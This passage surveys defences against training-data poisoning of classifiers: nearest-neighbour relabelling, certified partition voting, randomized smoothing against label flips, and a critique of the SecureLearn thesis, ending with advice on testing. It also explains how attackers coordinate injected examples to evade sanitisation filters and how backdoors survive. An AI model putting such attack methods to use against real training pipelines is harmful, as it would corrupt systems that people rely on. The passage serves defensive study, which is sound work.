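No choice of algorithm protects a model against every attack, so an owner who can't fully trust the training data needs another defence. TRIM and Proda apply only to regression, and robust tree training protects against altered inputs, not false labels. Other defences against poisoning work with many kinds of classifier. Goldblum and colleagues divide defences against label flipping into empirical and theoretical. Empirical defences have reduced the damage in experiments, but researchers have tested them against only some attacks. A theoretical defence comes with a proof, such as a certificate that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction.

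### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Sanitisation changes the training data before the model sees it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a simple version that compares each label with those of similar examples:

1. For each training example, find the k other examples with the closest features.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
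3. If the share is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
4. Train the model on the result, or repeat the procedure until no more labels change.

Suppose a spammer has relabelled a lottery email as "legitimate", k is 5 and η is 0.6. If four of the five most similar emails are labelled "spam", the share is 0.8, which is above η, so the email gets its true label back. The method works well against random flips. If all examples truly belong to the same class, out of two possible classes, and 20% of the labels are false, one pass with five neighbours reduces that to about 6%.

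Paudice and colleagues expected relabelling to work against chosen flips too, because an attacker seeking the most damage tends to flip labels far from the decision boundary, where the neighbours mostly agree. They tested linear classifiers on breast cancer data, spam emails and handwritten 1s and 7s, with 100 training examples each. Their attacker knew the training data and the model, and repeatedly flipped whichever label increased the error most. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on the emails and 6.0 on the digits. Relabelling brought the error back to about the clean level on the first two datasets and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse.

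The attacker in this experiment did not plan for the defence. The owner also chose k using 100 trusted validation examples, as many as there were training examples. Someone with that many trusted labels could have trained on them directly, so the results don't show how well the method works when trusted labels are scarce.

Relabelling can also make correct labels wrong. If most neighbours of the school's prize-giving invitation are spam, the method relabels it as spam, and the filter loses an example that could have helped it learn to let such emails through. A higher η preserves more correct labels like this one, but also more false ones.

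Paudice and colleagues note that the method can change genuine labels where the classes overlap. They expect this to affect both classes about equally and therefore do little harm, but that is less likely if one class is rare. Suppose 30% of the files of a certain kind are malware. After one pass with five neighbours and η at 0.5, only about 16% of them are labelled as malware. A model that learns this lower rate would miss all the malware of this kind if its owner flags only files with a malware probability above 0.2.

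### Attackers who expect the filter

Other sanitisation methods remove suspicious examples instead of relabelling them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Some remove examples that lie far from their class average or from their nearest neighbours, and another trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits badly. None of the older attacks in the study got past the filters.

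They then designed attacks that took the filters into account. By adding false examples equal to 3% of the clean training set, they raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with the filters in place. Their attacker had several advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the owner's training procedure.

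The filters failed because they flag unusual examples, and an attacker can coordinate false examples so that none of them is unusual. For instance, a false example is close to its neighbours if the attacker has placed others beside it. False examples may also have a low loss, because the poisoned model may fit them well. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of common sanitisation defences, which rely on poison lying far from clean data. A person might still notice something odd about the examples, but Koh and colleagues studied datasets too large for anyone to inspect.

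Koh and colleagues found that using a stronger penalty on the weights instead can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the small group of false examples without moving its boundary. In the five-point regression, the ridge penalty similarly increased the damage from a false example at (2, −2).

These attacks added examples to the training set, so they don't directly show how well relabelling copes with flipped labels. But relabelling has a similar weakness, because when flips are concentrated in one region, most of a point's neighbours can have false labels. Researchers also still publish defences against individual attacks. For example, *Defending against beta poisoning attacks in machine learning models* (Gürsoy, 2025) proposes four defences against that one attack, including two based on neighbours. An owner can't assume that such a defence will stop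 an attack it wasn't designed for.

### Voting over separate parts

A certificate does not depend on guessing what the attacker will do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and outputs the class with the most votes. One added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The proof holds for any learning algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data, including a decision tree or logistic regression with a fixed random seed.

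Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "spam" over "legitimate". Each "spam" vote the attacker changes narrows the gap by two, so 20 changes produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The certificate therefore covers 20 changes if "spam" has the lower number, but only 19 if "legitimate" does, because the twentieth change would then reverse the prediction.

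For any number of classes, the certificate is

⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where n_c is the number of votes for the winner, n_c′ is the number for another class, and t_c′ is 1 if that class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The outer brackets mean rounding down. The formula assumes that one false example gives the attacker full control of a part's vote. Many models would in fact vote as before, so the prediction may survive larger attacks than the certificate covers.

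The owner can calculate the certificate from data that is already poisoned. If the certificate covers 19 changes and the attacker made at most 19, the clean data differs from the owner's data by at most 19 changes, so it would have produced the same prediction.

#### Why a label flip can affect two parts

The part an example goes into must depend only on that example. If the owner assigned examples in order of arrival, one extra example could move all the later ones into different parts. Levine and Feizi instead use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part.

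Under the general certificate, adding or removing an example counts as one change, and altering an example counts as two. If the rule that assigns examples to parts uses the label, flipping the label can move the example to another part and put two votes at risk, so a certificate for 20 changes covers only 10 flips. If the rule uses only the features, the example stays in the same part and only one vote is at risk, so the same margin covers 20 flips.

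Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can only flip labels. It sorts the examples by their features and assigns them to the parts in turn. Because the attacker cannot change the features, each model can learn from the features of the whole training set, but only from the labels in its own part. The version's guarantee would not hold against data injection, because a single added example could change the positions of many others in the sorted order.

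#### How this differs from bagging

A random forest also takes a vote, but its ordinary bootstrap samples overlap. One false example appears in about 63% of them, so in a forest of 100 trees it could influence about 63 votes. A 70–30 result therefore doesn't provide the certificate that it would under partition voting. Bagging can provide a guarantee if each model trains on a small random sample, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the bounds as probabilistic, whereas those of partition voting are deterministic.

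An owner could still use forests by training one on each part. Anisetti and colleagues' vote of 21 forests had this structure, and on spam emails it withstood about 1,000 random flips. However, even a unanimous vote of 21 models can be certified against only ten changes. The certified number is much smaller because it has to cover an attacker who spreads the false examples over the parts in the most harmful way.

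#### The cost of small parts

A large certificate requires many parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's 2020 results for neural networks. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed images for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Parts | Training images per part, average | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
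|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

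On the digits, 509 changes are 0.8% of the training set, and the vote remained accurate even though each model was wrong about half the time. On the photographs, nine changes are less than 0.02% of the training set. Splitting the photographs into more parts reduced both the accuracy and the certificate, because the models became too weak to agree. Tabular data may pose the same problem, because a lender with 1,000 past loans would have only ten in each of 100 parts.

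The version for label flips did much better on the photographs. With 1,000 parts, it was 89.0% accurate and certified at least half of the test images against 392 flips. Levine and Feizi also used a specialised form of it to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 flips among 13,007 training labels. Such large certificates are probably possible only because these digits form two distinct groups even without labels.

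*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates of partition voting by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

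Partition voting also protects against backdoors. If the certificate for an input containing the trigger covers all the false examples, the vote is the same as it would have been with clean training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool a cleanly trained model, since if it did, the attack would be evasion.

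### Adding random flips to protect against chosen ones

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtains a certificate by adding noise to the labels. In principle, the method makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on every copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise flips many labels, a few more flips by an attacker hardly change the collection of noisy training sets, so they can't change a prediction that has a large enough majority.

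For two classes, let p be the majority's share of the vote. One version of the certificate covers r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

If 99% of the vote goes to one class, this bound covers no flips when q is 0.1 and 19 flips when q is 0.4. But more noise makes the classifiers less reliable, so the majority usually shrinks as q rises. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, which covers about twice as many flips for the same majority.

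Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so the defence uses ridge regression, coding the labels as 0 and 1 and predicting class 1 if the output is at least 0.5. The output is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features.

Suppose five training examples at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Without a penalty, the output at 2 is

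−0.2y₁ + 0·y₂ + 0.2y₃ + 0.4y₄ + 0.6y₅ = 1.

Flipping the label at 1 lowers the output to 0.6, which doesn't change the prediction, but flipping the label at 2 lowers it to 0.4, which does. Because random flips change only the labels in this sum, Rosenfeld and colleagues can bound the majority's share with a formula. They don't need to train any noisy models, and an unlucky sample can't make the certificate wrong.

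In their experiments, a separate neural network first turned each image into features. On a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, simple attacks could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it was correct and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels, for half of the test images. Levine and Feizi later certified predictions on CIFAR-10 against more than twice as many flips.

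The certificate applies separately to each prediction, so it holds even if the attacker uses all the label flips to target one person's loan application. It doesn't cover altered features or added examples, and it assumes that the attacker hasn't influenced the feature extractor. It also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct, so Rosenfeld and colleagues count only correct predictions in their results.

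The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not an ordinary logistic regression or forest. Guarantees for those models are weaker or cover something else. Gupta and colleagues (2025) give lower limits on the number of label flips needed before some linear classifier fits every label, but the predictions of an ordinarily trained classifier can change after fewer flips.

For single trees, Meyer and colleagues' 2021 proofs cover flipped labels directly, but usually only when the flips affect a fraction of a percent of the labels. Zaro's 2026 proofs for forests cover evasion but not false training data.

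### SecureLearn

Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, tested an empirical defence on trees and forests with more than two classes. The defence, SecureLearn, has three steps:

1. It relabels examples by a vote of their seven nearest neighbours. A label needs at least 40% of the votes, so three of the seven are enough.
2. It removes examples that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
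3. It adds slightly altered copies of training examples near the decision boundary, using scores for how important each feature is to the model.

The last step replaces ordinary adversarial training, which did not protect forests against poisoning in an earlier experiment in the thesis. When an attacker relabelled outliers among skin images at a rate of 10%, an adversarially trained forest's accuracy fell from 80% to 58%. But the replacement may not use the importance scores as intended. The printed formula adds 0.01 to every feature whose value and importance are not negative, so the scores would make no difference for ordinary pixel values.

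Paracha tested SecureLearn against three attacks at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. The first flips random labels, the second relabels outliers, and the third injects copies of one class's examples under another label. The table shows results at 20% for three datasets: Iris, which has 150 flowers from three species, and MNIST and USPS, which are collections of handwritten digits. The last column shows results for Paudice and colleagues' relabelling method.

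| Model | Dataset | Recall, random flips | F1, random flips | F1, relabelled outliers | F1 with simple relabelling, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Iris | 92.1% | 92.0% | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| Forest | MNIST | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| Forest | USPS | 89.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 78.8% |
| Tree | Iris | 83.3% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| Tree | MNIST | 77.4% | 74.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
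| Tree | USPS | 79.8% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 76.1% |

SecureLearn scored higher than simple relabelling in five of the six rows, but its absolute scores suggest that a forest may have done worse with it than without it. Khan and Abusaqer's undefended forest lost less than one percentage point on MNIST at the same rate of random flips, and a clean forest in the July 2026 preprint was 94.3% accurate on these digits.

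The low scores may come from the test set, which the thesis describes as a split of the combined clean and poisoned data. If the test labels were poisoned too, even a perfect model would score only about 80% at a 20% poisoning rate. The forest's recall on MNIST under random flips roughly fits this, falling from 90.8% at a 10% rate to 86.3% at 15% and 83.4% at 20%.

The claim that accuracy stayed above 90% is also hard to compare with other studies, because it may not refer to ordinary accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier had a recall of only about 57% on MNIST, where ordinary accuracy should be close to average recall because the ten classes are almost equally common. Paracha may have scored each class separately against all the others, which counts each correct "not a 7" answer as a success. With ten equal classes, a recall of 57% would then give an accuracy of 91%.

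Paracha reports that SecureLearn detected 52–66% of the randomly flipped labels on MNIST when the model to be trained was a forest, but 96–98% when it was a naive Bayes classifier. The relabelling and removal steps, as described, don't depend on the model, so the detection rates should be similar. The comparison with a third defence, which rejects examples that harm performance, is also doubtful because that defence's results on Iris and MNIST are almost identical.

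Paracha tested SecureLearn only against attackers who didn't adapt to the defence or know the model's settings, and didn't test it against backdoors. This evidence is narrower than the thesis's claim that SecureLearn is "attack-agnostic". Paracha also acknowledges that SecureLearn might not distinguish poisoned network traffic from unusual but harmless traffic. Simple relabelling has the same difficulty with rare but honest cases.

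### How to test a model before relying on it

An owner should set aside a test set with labels from a trusted source before anyone cleans or relabels the data. If the attacker has altered the test set too, the results can favour the poisoned model. For example, suppose 60% of the 7s in both the training and test sets are labelled "1". A model that classifies every 7 as a 1 then scores 60% on the test 7s, while a model that classifies them all correctly scores only 40%. Sanitising the test set is also risky, because it may remove unusual but correctly labelled examples that the defence handles badly.

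The test set needs enough examples of each class that matters. If it contains 50 malware files, a detector that catches 80% of malware in general could easily score from about 69% to 91%. With 500 files, the range narrows to about 76–84%. The owner should report recall and precision for every class, not only overall accuracy.

The next step is to poison copies of the training set at rates that outsiders could realistically achieve. Random label flips are a useful baseline, but they can make a forest look much safer than it is. The owner should also test flips chosen to do as much damage as possible, for instance with a greedy search or a surrogate model. If outsiders can add examples, the owner should test data injection and backdoors too, and measure a backdoor's success rate on inputs that contain its trigger. Adding one copy of a chosen input with a false label is a quick way to test how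 easily an attacker can change a single prediction.

The owner should repeat each test with several random seeds, varying the choice of training examples, the choice of labels to flip and the training itself. Every test should be run with and without the defence, on both clean and poisoned data. The clean-data results show how much the defence harms the model's performance when nobody attacks.

Finally, the simulated attacker should know the defence and plan around it. In a greedy search, this means rerunning sanitisation and training for each candidate attack and measuring the damage to the resulting model. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own defence, and the number of label flips they needed was reasonably close to the number the certificate covered. If there is a certificate, the owner should compare it with the number of examples an attacker could realistically control, because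 a certificate for nine changes offers little protection if one user can submit a hundred spam reports.
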